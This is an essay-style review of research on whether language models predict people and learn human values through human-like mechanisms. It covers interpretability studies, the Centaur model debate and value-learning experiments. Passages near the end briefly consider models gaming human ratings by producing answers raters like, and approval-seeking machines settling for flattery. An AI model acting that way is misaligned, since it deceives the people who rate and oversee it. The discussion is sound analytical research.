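At each point in a text, a language model holds a long list of numbers that its layers update. Researchers can look for a "direction" in these numbers, a pattern of increases and decreases that correlates with some concept. They can then add that pattern while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Finding the pattern alone wouldn't show whether it affects what the model does or only correlates with it.

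*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes such an intervention on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using stories in the style of Maxi and his chocolate. The model nearly always identified a character's belief when it was true, but only a third of the time when it was false, because it usually answered as if the character knew what the reader knew. The researchers then added a direction for statements that are true from the character's point of view but actually false.

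| Question about the character | Accuracy for true beliefs, before and after | Accuracy for false beliefs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| What does the character believe? | 95%, 85% | 33%, 66% |
| What will the character do? | 92%, 88% | 30%, 41% |
| What must the character believe, given what he did? | 91%, 61% | 22%, 44% |

Adding a random direction left the 33 percent unchanged. Some of the improvement on false beliefs probably came from a general push away from the reader's knowledge, since the model got worse at true ones. Still, the share of cases in which it got both versions of the first question right rose from 31 to 58 percent, so it was not just trading one kind of mistake for another. The effect on predicted actions was much smaller, and a theory of people is supposed to predict actions from beliefs. Larger models already needed less help at the time. Without any intervention,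 GPT-4 got both versions right 97 percent of the time for the first question, but only 40 percent for the last.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a mechanism for keeping such beliefs apart. As the model reads about two characters who each handle different objects, it attaches something like a tag to each character, object and result. When asked what one of them believes, the model uses the tags to look back and retrieve the right result. This process could supply the inputs to a simulation, though it sounds more like bookkeeping than imagination. A person who simulates Maxi also has to keep his belief apart from her own before she can reason from it.

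These studies are good evidence that models do more than match surface patterns, at least in short, simple stories. They don't show whether the models apply a theory of how minds work or simulate them. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) suggests that a model might use the same mechanisms to attribute beliefs and to work out what a speaker is implying, because reusing mechanisms helps a system compress a great deal of data. The same pressure to compress might lead a model to use one mechanism both to make its own choices and to predict other people's.

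### Deciding and predicting

Hurley's test for simulation is whether a mechanism is reused. To apply it to a language model, a researcher could find the parts that influence the model's own choice between a sure three dollars and an 80 percent chance of four, then alter those parts while the model predicts a person's choice. The test would need a control, because the model has to understand the gamble in both cases, so some of the same parts will be active whatever method it uses. The control could be predicting the choices of a simple program that always picks the larger prize. If altering a part shifted the model's own choices and its predictions for people, but not its predictions for the program, that would be fairly strong evidence for simulation.

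Nobody seems to have published this test. The nearest thing is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories about a character feeling each of 171 emotions. They calculated a direction for each emotion from the model's internal activity on these stories. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into chess-style ratings. "Be trusted with something important to someone" was rated 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people was rated 583.

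Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to have high ratings. When the researchers added that direction while the model processed an activity's description, the activity's rating rose by 212 points on average. Adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303 points. So directions derived from stories about fictional characters changed the model's stated preferences for its own activities.

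This is roughly what reuse would look like, but theory-theorists can explain it too, because someone with a theory of emotions would also apply one concept of hostility to herself and to others. To show reuse in Hurley's sense, researchers would need to show that the same directions change the model's predictions of what a person will choose, and that the model uses the same process of deciding, as well as the same concept, for itself and for others.

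Hurley's requirement that a mechanism be used outside its primary job is also hard to apply to language models. A person uses her decision-making mainly to make her own choices, and borrows it to predict other people. A language model first learns to predict what people write, and companies later train it to act as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the Assistant to a character in a novel and the model to the novel's author. If they are right, the model makes its own choices partly by predicting a character, so it borrows prediction to make decisions. Finding that the model uses the same parts to decide and to predict people would then show that its decisions resemble predictions about a person, but not whether those predictions come from information or from a human-like process.

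Some of the models' mistakes also suggest that they use the same machinery to reason and to predict people. Training models to answer correctly made them worse at predicting how people reason, and Claude's simulated players made more profitable choices than real players did. People make similar mistakes when they fail to set aside their own knowledge, and simulation theorists take this as a sign that people use their own minds to predict others. If a model had a separate theory of human shortcuts, that theory should survive when the model learns to reason better. But the training may have damaged such a theory, or given the model a habit of answering correctly whatever the question.

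Models don't treat themselves and other people identically, though. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) cites a finding that language models agreed with distressing statements more readily when answering for a simulated person than for themselves, even before their training as assistants. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), which takes simulation theory as inspiration for designing machines, discusses a 2024 method by Carauleanu and colleagues that reduces the distance between a model's representations of itself and of others. It objects that the method depends on first identifying those representations correctly, which is also a difficulty for the reuse test.

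### A workspace nobody designed

According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its work in specialized processes that run automatically, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared space that many of these processes can read. In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence of something similar inside Claude (Gurnee et al., *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The researchers looked for internal representations that the model is ready to put into words. For each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, they estimated how much a small change in its internal activity would affect its chance of producing that word, immediately or later. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to pick out what the model is generally disposed to talk about, rather than what it happens to say in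 one context.

They call the result the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity in any layer, but it supports more than speech. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for the country's currency before the euro, gave the franc instead of the peseta. But it went on writing in Spanish, so the J-space seems to matter for reasoning about the language but not for using it routinely. When the researchers suppressed the most active contents of the J-space, the model kept most of its basic abilities but lost much of its flexible reasoning.

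Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired this work, find the parallels close but also list differences. The J-space can hold about 25 concepts at once, though these may amount to about six coherent ideas, while people can usually hold three or four items in mind. In the brain, activity circulates in loops that sustain a thought, but in a language model it passes through the layers in one direction for each new piece of text. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of events. Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary after several exchanges with one of the researchers at Anthropic, so it isn't entirely independent. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction of the method on an open model.

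Nobody designed the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache think it emerged in training because it is useful for flexible planning. If they are right, a system that is physically very unlike a brain can become organized somewhat like one because that organization helps it do its task. This supports the idea that a good predictor of people might develop some human-like machinery without copying the brain.

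We can learn much less from it about how the model predicts people. A person can reason deliberately by applying a theory or by imagining herself in someone else's place, and a model presumably could too. It would be more informative to replace Ruth's belief about the ferry in the J-space, leave the model's other information unchanged, and see whether its prediction of her next step changed accordingly. If it did, that would show that the prediction depends on a representation of her belief, but we would still need the reuse test to find out whether the rest of the process resembles how the model makes its own choices.

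### Brain scans and the ascription fallacy

Binz and colleagues looked for human-like processing in Centaur, the model they had fine-tuned on psychology experiments, by comparing its internal states with brain scans of 94 people playing a game. In the game, a first choice usually leads to the expected place, where a second choice may win a reward. The researchers used two parts of each person's session to fit a formula that predicted activity in each brain region from Centaur's internal states, then tested it on a third part. Although Centaur was never trained on brain data, its states predicted brain activity better than those of Llama, the model it came from, and much better than those of a traditional psychological model.

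The improvement nearly disappeared when Binz and colleagues repeated the comparison on a task less like the training data, using brain scans of five people reading a thousand short sentences. Fine-tuning raised the correlation with brain activity by an average of 0.007 across the model's layers, and the gain wasn't statistically significant at any single layer.

*Not Even Wrong* objects that this method fits a separate formula for every person and brain region, and that a model that predicts choices better would naturally contain more of the task information that people's brains also track. A scoreboard would also correlate with a spectator's brain, because both track the same match. The objection seems right. The result shows that fine-tuning gave Centaur's states more of the information that matters to people in the game, but it doesn't show that Centaur processes that information as they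 do.

*Not Even Wrong* also objects that Centaur could have learned to predict people who don't exist. If it were trained on records of participants whose memories improve as time passes, or who remember long lists better than short ones, it would probably predict them well, whereas a serious theory of human memory rules out such people. But this objection does little to weaken the claim that Centaur acquired human-like processes, because what a model could have learned from other data doesn't show what it learned from human data.

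Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accuse Centaur's admirers of the "ascription fallacy", which is to take human-level performance as evidence of human-like mechanisms. An airplane flies without working like a bird. They list four things that, according to established theory, people do in the two-choice game:

1. They adjust their estimates a little after each outcome.
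2. They plan by combining how likely each first choice is to lead to each place with what they expect to find there.
3. They keep the first choice in mind until they see the result.
4. They can hold only a few items in memory at once.

They judge that Centaur meets only the third requirement, because the whole record of the game stays in its input. They rate its resemblance to human mechanisms at 0.17 out of 1 and its overall plausibility as a model of human thinking at 0.42.

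The fourth judgment is hard to dispute, since Centaur can consult thousands of words at once. The first two depend more on Centaur's general design than on what happens inside it. Da Pelo and colleagues hold that it can't learn from each outcome because its parameters stay fixed during the game. But language models can adjust to feedback in their input without changing their parameters, as people presumably do when they keep a running tally in their heads. Similarly, a single pass through the layers might combine probabilities with expected rewards in a way nobody has found yet. To find out, researchers would need to search for those quantities and alter them, as others have done with beliefs.

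Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that general-purpose models can match Centaur without its special training. They gave five models information about the game's rewards, including which choices would pay off on the current round, which players don't know when they choose. They then compared the models' choices with people's. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on the same kind of measure as Centaur, slightly worse than Centaur's published 0.51 (lower is better). Without the information about the current round, the two models that the researchers retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, hardly better than guessing. The researchers report this themselves and describe the comparison with Centaur as approximate, because they estimated their scores by a different method.

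Their brain-scan comparison is more successful at making a narrower point, which is that a model can easily produce a high correlation with brain data without doing anything like what a brain does. They asked general-purpose models to write down the activity they expected in 14 brain regions at each choice. The models had seen an example of a typical pattern, and their answers correlated with people's real activity at up to 0.93, although they got the actual amounts badly wrong. This figure can't be compared with Centaur's, which measures something else.

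Both papers are right that prediction alone can't establish a human-like mechanism, and for the same reason it can't rule one out. If the critics are right that Centaur lacks the mechanisms people use in these games, its accuracy is evidence that a system can predict people without sharing those mechanisms.

### Similar pictures of the world

Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that good predictors tend to become alike. They compared neural networks with different designs and training data, and found that more capable networks were more alike in which things they represented as similar. This held to some extent even between networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text. They think this happens because the networks all learn from the same world, and there are fewer ways to represent it well for many tasks than for one. If this applies to people as well as to objects,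 a Martian who predicted us well enough would sort our behavior into something like our own categories.

Sofroniew and colleagues found a similarity of this kind between Claude and people. The model's 171 emotion directions differ most in how pleasant the emotion is, and another main difference is how calm or excited it is. Psychologists have long found that the same two dimensions organize people's judgments of emotions. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, the emotions' positions in the model correlated with those ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for excitement.

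This kind of agreement can't show that a stranger would arrive at our categories. Claude learned about emotions from human writing, which already sorts them the way people do, and Sofroniew and colleagues note that a simple analysis of the emotion words might give the same result. The networks in Huh's comparison also learned from photographs that people took and captions that people wrote. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that different kinds of data contain different information. Someone who has read about a color but never seen it, for example, might lack something that reading can't supply. Even if a predictor agreed completely with people about which things are similar, we still wouldn't know how it gets from those similarities to its predictions. Such agreement would satisfy the weakest reading of "human-like machinery", which only requires a system to represent situations as people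 do.

### One predictor, many people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that predicting a person can be harder than being that person. A language model learns to predict the writing of everyone in its training text. Someone who writes in her diary that it rained all morning only had to look out of the window, but a model would have to forecast the weather to predict that sentence before she wrote it. A perfect predictor of all human text would therefore need abilities that no human writer has, and nothing in its training requires it to think like a human.

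Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a related argument in the same year, proposing that a chatbot be thought of as a system that plays characters and can switch between them. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object. Unlike a person playing the game, it may not have a particular object in mind. If the user asks it to reveal the answer several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers.

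More recent findings support parts of this picture. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to the Assistant and didn't find convincing evidence of one. The emotion directions mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the current phrase, and the model retrieves a particular person's emotion when the text mentions that person again. One might expect an author to keep track of characters' emotions this way, whereas a person's own mood can last for hours.

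The model Gurnee and colleagues studied already had a J-space before it was trained as an assistant, and the training gave that space the Assistant's point of view. Afterwards, concepts such as empathy and concern for safety appeared there while the model was still reading a user's message. When the model played another character, the J-space contained "fictional". So training may produce one character that is more than a passing role and that keeps some track of when it is playing another. It is hard to say whether this makes the model more like a person or only a better author.

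Neither Yudkowsky's argument nor Shanahan's rules out simulation. A system that resembles no particular person can still contain processes that many people share, such as getting confused by a long chain of reasoning, and adjust them for each person, as Gordon expects human simulators to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that simulation seems to require a body and a mental and emotional life, which makes it hard to imagine in a language model. But it also notes that producing what a character would say is much like taking that character's perspective. It concludes that how the distinction between the two theories applies is even less clear for models than for people.

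Yudkowsky's argument also concerns a perfect predictor, and real models are far from perfect. A limited model might use the fewest resources by reproducing a human shortcut in one case and storing a fact about people in another. It might predict that Ruth will mind missing the wedding because its training data included many accounts of people who minded, and still work out what she will do about the ferry by searching for the best way across.

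## Whether learning human values requires human-like cognition

A machine could predict exactly how Ruth will try to reach the wedding without caring whether she gets there, so researchers who want machines to help people need more than prediction. They hope a machine can infer what people value without anyone having to write it all down, which they call value learning. The term covers three tasks, and an argument about one may not apply to the others.

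Suppose Ruth has a software assistant that can book boats and send messages for her. It has to predict what she values, for instance that she would rather arrive in wet shoes than miss the ceremony. It also has to extend her values to cases she has never considered. If the sea is too rough, it could show a lifelike image of Ruth on a screen at the wedding and have it give a speech in her voice. She might think this a lovely idea or a fraud on her brother, and her past choices may not show which. Finally, it has to act on her values, which takes more than predicting and extending them. A swindler could do both very well and use what he learned to sell her a seat on a boat that doesn't exist.

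Centaur and the simulated survey respondents were attempts at prediction, but most arguments that a machine needs a human-like mind to learn values are about the other two tasks.

### Drives a machine would have to share

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks human values depend heavily on innate drives. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out more or less blank and learns from experience. The "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on logic that the genes specify. One can build an argument for shared drives from this picture:

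1. A learning system can learn almost anything, and its reward signals determine what it comes to want.
2. In people, the genes supply the basic reward signals. They make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and they cover dozens of other things.
3. Some of these signals are social, and compassion, friendship, norm-following and the sense of justice grow out of them.
4. So a machine that had all our experiences but different reward signals would not come to want what we want.

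Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses the first step and predicts that some of the most useful ideas for making AI safe will come from studying how the steering system teaches the rest of the brain. The third step is the least certain, because nobody knows how genes could produce a drive like compassion. Ruth's brain learned the concept of her brother being upset, so her genes can't contain a rule that mentions it. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem and offers only a sketch of a solution.

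In a related 2016 proposal, Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay argued that human values combine values shared with other mammals, human intelligence, and thousands of years of culture. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp had identified emotional systems common to mammals, including fear, rage, care for the young, grief and play. Sarma and Hay thought that such findings could give a machine a starting point for learning what people value. The machine would have information about grief without having to feel it, and theory-theorists say that people have this kind of information about one another.

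The argument from drives concerns what would make a machine care about our values. Even if all four steps are right, a machine without our drives might still predict those values well, much as the twelve people who had never felt pain could rate the pain of a toothache. The argument also does not show that shared drives are the only way to make a machine care. According to the fourth step, a machine with different rewards would come to want different things, but some of those things might suit us very well. Designers could reward a machine directly for helping people, and it might then lack our envy as well as our hunger. It is unclear whether they could specify such a reward correctly.

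Byrnes himself doesn't claim necessity. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he describes reverse-engineering human social instincts as one path to safe AI. He gives his reason for taking it in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. ("Alignment" here means getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue.) If people are capable of bringing about a good future, then sufficiently human-like machines probably are too. If people aren't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. This is a sensible reason to try the path, but a machine would count as sufficiently human-like only if it had good social motives, and Byrnes says that nobody knows what code would produce them. In *My AGI safety research: 2025 review, ’26 plans*, he reports great progress on how drives such as compassion might work in the brain, and much slower progress on turning this into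 a method for machines. He compares the second kind of work to wading through waist-deep mud. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

### Learning values from other people

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that alignment researchers should pay far more attention to how people form their values, because people are the only generally intelligent beings we can study. A child's genes can't specify who her future friends will be, yet she will probably come to care about them. Some process inside her turns crude rewards and ordinary experience into concern for particular people. Understanding that process would help anyone trying to build a machine that cares about people. The human example shows that such concern can be learned, but it doesn't rule out other ways of producing it.

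In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) points out that by having children, people have always produced new agents with human-level intelligence, over whom they have limited control and whose values may differ from theirs. Parents still usually pass on many of their values, and LaCroix thinks this is because they can talk to their children. He argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment.

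His argument treats aligning values as a problem of coordination between two parties who know different things. A simple signal is enough for a simple value, as when Ruth points at the boat and then at the mainland. But she also wants to arrive before the vows, unless that means asking a favor of the man she owes money, and pointing won't tell her assistant that. Language can, because its parts combine to describe a goal in as much detail as anyone likes. Engineers usually give a learning machine a score to maximize instead, and the score only approximates what they want. The machine has no other information about their goal, so it will pursue the score even when that doesn't give them what they want.

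LaCroix thinks his arguments at least make it plausible that language is highly valuable for aligning values, which seems right. His stronger claim is that a shared language is necessary, but even if that is true, it doesn't imply that a shared kind of mind is necessary. LaCroix also cites evidence that people with less in common need a richer language to understand each other. So a machine that resembled us less would need to be told more, which suggests that language can partly make up for the differences.

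Byrnes could reply that a child listens because she already wants her parents' approval, and that the same lecture would have no effect on a creature that didn't. The strength of this reply depends on how much of our values comes from drives, and some researchers think not very much does. They think the brain learns concepts such as fairness largely by predicting what people say and do, roughly as a language model learns. On their account, drives are strong when someone is hungry or in danger, but they give little guidance to a person who is safe and well fed, whose ideas about what she should do come mostly from her culture.

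There are good reasons to think that people learn their values largely from language. People with similar drives hold very different values in different societies. They also change their minds after a conversation or a book, and hold values that contradict each other, which is easier to explain if values come from other people's talk than if a fixed set of rewards dictates them. If values are mostly concepts learned from language, a machine can learn them from the same language. It could even live up to them better than people do, since it would learn the kindness that people profess without the hunger and jealousy that interfere with it. Claude's internal emotion directions, which came from stories and influenced its stated preferences, may be a small example of learning values this way.

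But the cultural account still needs something to connect a concept to action. A word like "fair" motivates people because their parents and friends reward fairness and disapprove of its absence, and people care about that approval. A machine could learn the concept perfectly from text and have no motive to act on it. So the account is a strong argument that machines can predict human values without our drives, and a fairly strong argument that they can extend them. On this account, the problem in getting a machine to be motivated by those values is how to attach its goals to concepts it already has, rather than how to copy our drives.

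If people come to like an idea partly because they keep hearing it alongside things they already like, then repeated pairing alone can change their values, as propagandists know. A machine that learned its values from associations in text could pick up bad ones in the same way.

### Which cases count as alike

To extend Ruth's values to the image on the screen, her assistant has to decide what the case resembles. It is like a phone call in some ways and like sending an impostor in others. People mostly agree on such comparisons, at least roughly, but an outsider might not agree with them.

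An outsider could also describe people accurately and still get their values wrong. It could treat a woman named Ruth as a system that keeps its water and minerals in balance, as a consumer who wants exactly what she buys, or as a single agent together with her telephone. Each description predicts something, but "do what Ruth wants" would mean something different under each, and only a few of those meanings match what Ruth would call her wishes. A machine whose descriptions lacked some feature that people find obvious might miss a whole side of what they value. It might also draw distinctions that don't matter to them.

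One suggestion is to build a machine that keeps people's options open. It would need to know much less about their goals, because almost any goal is easier to reach for someone who is healthy, rich and free to choose. But it would still have to know what counts as a person and as a choice, and it might keep someone alive and wealthy without doing much about her pain.

Sunayana Rane and colleagues argued in 2023 that a learner may need to model people's concepts before it can infer their values from their behavior. Suppose a man always takes the long way around a hedge that has a gap in it, because he thinks of hedges as solid and has never looked for an opening. A machine that detects the gap and assumes he is aware of it will conclude that he enjoys the longer walk. To avoid this mistake, the machine would have to model how he thinks of the hedge, but it wouldn't have to think of the hedge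 that way itself.

### Fifty actions and ten kinds of value

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested whether machines that judge similarity as people do learn human values faster and make fewer harmful choices while learning. The degree to which two systems agree on what is similar is called their representational alignment.

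Their learners judge an unfamiliar action by its similarity to familiar ones. One of the methods, kernel regression, computes

predicted ratings = K\* K⁻¹ y

where y is the list of ratings that the learner has seen, K is a table of similarities among the actions it has rated, and K\* is a table of similarities between the new actions and the rated ones. In effect, each old rating counts for more if its action resembles the new one. Suppose a machine knows that people rate stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper at 10 out of 100 and paying for a cup of coffee at 60, and it has to guess about refusing to pay a taxi driver. Most people would find this more like stealing. With weights of 0.8 for the theft and 0.2 for the coffee, a simple weighted average gives 20. A machine that went by the words "pay for" might reverse the weights, and it would get 50.

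The theory predicts that learners will do worse the more their similarities differ from people's, and that errors in K\* will do more damage than errors in K. Wynn and colleagues first tested the basic prediction in a simulation. They invented actions with moral scores and gave learners a table of similarities computed from those scores. The learner repeatedly chose from the available actions and received a reward close to the chosen action's score. It finished when it had picked the best available action five times in a row. To make the similarities less accurate, the researchers then replaced up to 50 of the scores with random ones when computing the table.

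They ran more than 2,300 such experiments with three kinds of learner. Learners with higher representational alignment tended to earn higher rewards (correlations of 0.65 to 0.75), make fewer immoral choices (−0.70 to −0.80), and finish in fewer rounds (−0.61 to −0.74). Learners with very bad tables did worse than a standard method that learns about each action separately, so a misleading sense of similarity can be worse than none. The simulation is a little too favorable to the theory, however, because a table computed from moral scores already contains most of what the learner has to learn.

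The experiments with human ratings avoid this. Wynn and colleagues took 50 short descriptions of actions from a dataset about justice, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume party". Without mentioning morality, they paid 200 Americans to rate how similar pairs of actions were, and collected more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten aspects of value, with 20 people per aspect.

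The researchers also obtained similarity scores for the same pairs from 20 language models. They prompted some models to rate the pairs. The other models turned each description into a list of numbers, and the researchers measured how close the lists were. They then correlated each model's ranking of the pairs by similarity with the human ranking. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4's was the highest.

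Each model's table of similarities then went to a kernel regression learner. It had 1,000 rounds to learn about 25 of the actions, with rewards close to the human ratings. After that it had to choose among the other 25 without any further learning. Here are the correlations between a model's representational alignment and how well its learner did:

| Aspect of value | Average rating of choices while learning | Average rating of choices among new actions | Bad choices among new actions |
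|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Human-like similarities helped much more with new actions than with those the learner could try itself. For nine of the ten aspects, similarities between old and new actions mattered more for handling the new actions than similarities among the old ones, as the theory predicted. For morality, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.50, respectively. The exception was difficulty, but Wynn and colleagues don't consider its reversed correlation statistically significant, and they suspect that an action's difficulty depends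 too much on who is doing it.

The results on safety during learning are less clear-cut. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices (those rated below 50) while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices were rated only just below 50, and that these learners made far fewer very bad ones. Every learner had the same 1,000 rounds, so this part of the work couldn't show whether human-like similarities made learning faster. The evidence that they did comes from the simulation.

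In a control experiment, they rewarded learners for the number of letters in an action's description, and a similarity table based on length beat the human one during learning. When the rewards were moral ratings, learners made an average of 38 bad choices during learning with the human table and 594 with the length table. So human similarities help with learning things that people care about, but not with everything. In another test, the researchers gradually mixed human similarities into each language model's own, and every model performed better. This makes it more likely that the similarities themselves cause the improvement, rather than some other advantage of the better models.

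An early version of the paper describes representational alignment as necessary for machines to conform to human values. The final version says that it "supports" learning them, which fits the evidence better. Wynn and colleagues also had nine chatbots play the game in ordinary text, and most of them averaged less than one immoral choice. The link between representational alignment and reward nearly vanished (a correlation of 0.1). GPT-4 was one of the nine, although its similarity ratings matched people's only moderately. The chatbots had presumably learned during training what people approve of, so they could do well even if their similarity ratings matched people's poorly.

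The learners in the control experiment received human similarity judgments as a table of numbers from a survey, and nothing else about them was human-like. This suggests that if a machine needs human categories to extend our values, it can get them as information about people, at least where someone has collected that information. A table covering 50 actions is easy to collect, but nobody could make one for every situation Ruth's assistant might face, so the machine would have to learn to fill in the rest.

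### Intentions and consequences

Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, argue that a machine needs certain mental abilities to notice when a value is at stake. A system has weak alignment if its training or instructions lead it to behave acceptably in common situations without understanding why. Privacy can work this way, because someone can list the kinds of personal data that the system must not reveal. Dignity can't, because there is no agreed definition and no list of the ways to offend against it. For values like this they call for strong alignment, which requires three things:

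- an understanding of what human values are
- the ability to reason about people's intentions
- the ability to represent what actions cause

To illustrate the difference, they gave seven prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023 and 2024. Three of the prompts mentioned dignity. In one, a policeman in nineteenth-century South Africa orders an Indian man off the sidewalk. All three chatbots recognized the threat to his dignity and explained it well. The other four prompts described situations that threatened a value without naming it. In twelve attempts at these prompts, the chatbots noticed the problem once and gave mixed results twice.

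Seven prompts are too few to establish much, and far more capable models have appeared since. Still, the chatbots could define dignity when asked but didn't recognize that it mattered when nobody mentioned it. This is Heal's problem of relevance again, and a machine that can't solve it will apply our values only where someone has already mentioned them.

The first condition nearly restates the goal, so it is hard to dispute. The other two seem right for many cases. An assistant that can't tell a joke from an insult, or foresee that the groom will find out about the fake speech, will extend Ruth's values badly. But Khamassi and colleagues explicitly say that a machine needn't meet the conditions the way people do. They think human-like abilities currently look most promising, which is a judgment about research strategy. They also expect a strongly aligned system to keep some human failings,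 including ones that existing AI systems sometimes avoid.

### Slightly wrong about people

Inferring values from behavior requires a model of how people choose, and a nearly correct model does not always give nearly correct values.

Suppose a man would just as soon have $100 today as $110 next week. A machine that models people as discounting the future at a steady rate will infer that each week of waiting divides the value of money to him by 1.1. Over 52 weeks the divisor is 1.1^52, or about 142, so $100 a year from now would be worth about 70 cents to him today. A machine managing his money on that basis would let him give up his pension for a small sum today. But he may just dislike having to wait at all, and once he has to wait a year, he may be quite willing to wait another week for ten dollars more. Both models fit the choice the machine observed, but their estimates of what his pension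 is worth to him differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

In 2022, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that small errors in a model of human behavior can, in the worst case, lead to arbitrarily large errors in the values inferred with it. They also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the inferred values grows only in proportion to the error in the model. In 2024, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate concluded more pessimistically that inferring goals from behavior is highly sensitive to errors in the model, including a wrong discount rate.

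This is an argument for having a good model of people, and a human-like mind is one source of such a model. The man's neighbor probably knows from his own case that wanting money now is different from not caring about old age. But a machine could also learn this from research on impatience, or by asking the man a second question. Human minds make such errors too. The husbands and wives who expected their spouses to claim too much credit had a slightly wrong model of people they knew extremely well.

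The format in which a machine records values can also distort them. The usual approach represents a person as maximizing a reward, a single number for each outcome. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that this leaves out how some values depend on others. Ruth wants a seat on the boat because she wants to be at the wedding, and she wants that because she loves her brother. A machine that had only learned to score boat rides highly might still book one after the couple moved the wedding to the island where she lives. More data about Ruth's ferry trips wouldn't fix this if the machine had nowhere to store the reason for them. People store such reasons without effort, but nothing in the argument suggests that only people can.

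### Knowing and caring

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can. He thought this should reassure those who had expected that getting human values into a machine would be very hard. The judgments of Delphi and several later models also closely matched people's on ordinary moral cases. However, the models failed on some cases that researchers had altered, so their knowledge of human values may have gaps.

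Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never doubted that a capable machine would understand what people value, only that anyone could make it care. Their reply is correct, but limited. The chatbots in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues made hardly any immoral choices, but the researchers had told them to get the highest reward, which was the human rating. The chatbots' choices showed that they knew what people would approve of. If the researchers had rewarded disapproval, a chatbot could have used the same knowledge to pick the worst action every time, unless something else in its training stopped it.

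Barnett's point still has some weight. If a machine had no concept of what people value, nobody could train it to pursue that concept. Models now have the concept, or something close to it, so the remaining task is to get them to act on it. Companies already train chatbots with human ratings of their answers, and this plainly changes how the chatbots behave. It is much less clear whether the training makes models pursue human values as they understand them or teaches them to produce answers that raters like. The two would look the same until a model faced a situation where a bad action would get a good rating.

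Some people understand others well but don't care about them. Byrnes, in a discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, attributes sociopathy mainly to weakness in two drives, approval reward and sympathy reward. Roughly, approval reward makes it pleasant when others think well of us, and sympathy reward makes it pleasant when they are doing well. He thinks sociopaths care little about prestige, though some have a strong drive to dominate, which he traces to a different source. If he is right, a person can have human categories and a human upbringing, understand intentions well, and still lack the motive to care about others. General human-likeness therefore wouldn't be enough to make a machine care about people, because it would need these particular drives or a substitute for them.

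Having human social drives isn't enough to ensure good values. Byrnes lists spite alongside compassion among the products of social instincts, and the full title of *Social drives 1* describes sympathy reward as running "from compassion to dehumanization". Khamassi and colleagues quote the philosopher Kathinka Evers, who observed that people are very good at understanding dignity as something only their own ethnic group has. Human decency has also had to work mostly among people of roughly equal strength, who can punish one another and need one another's help. People who escape those limits have often behaved terribly, and a very capable machine might escape them altogether.

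Anyone building a machine with human-like drives would therefore have to choose which drives to copy and how strong to make them. Byrnes doesn't claim that approval reward would guarantee a safe machine. A machine that wanted approval might settle for flattery, as people do, or adopt the beliefs of those around it. Leaving out spite might also weaken anger at injustice, since the two may share some machinery, and nobody yet knows how to keep one without the other.
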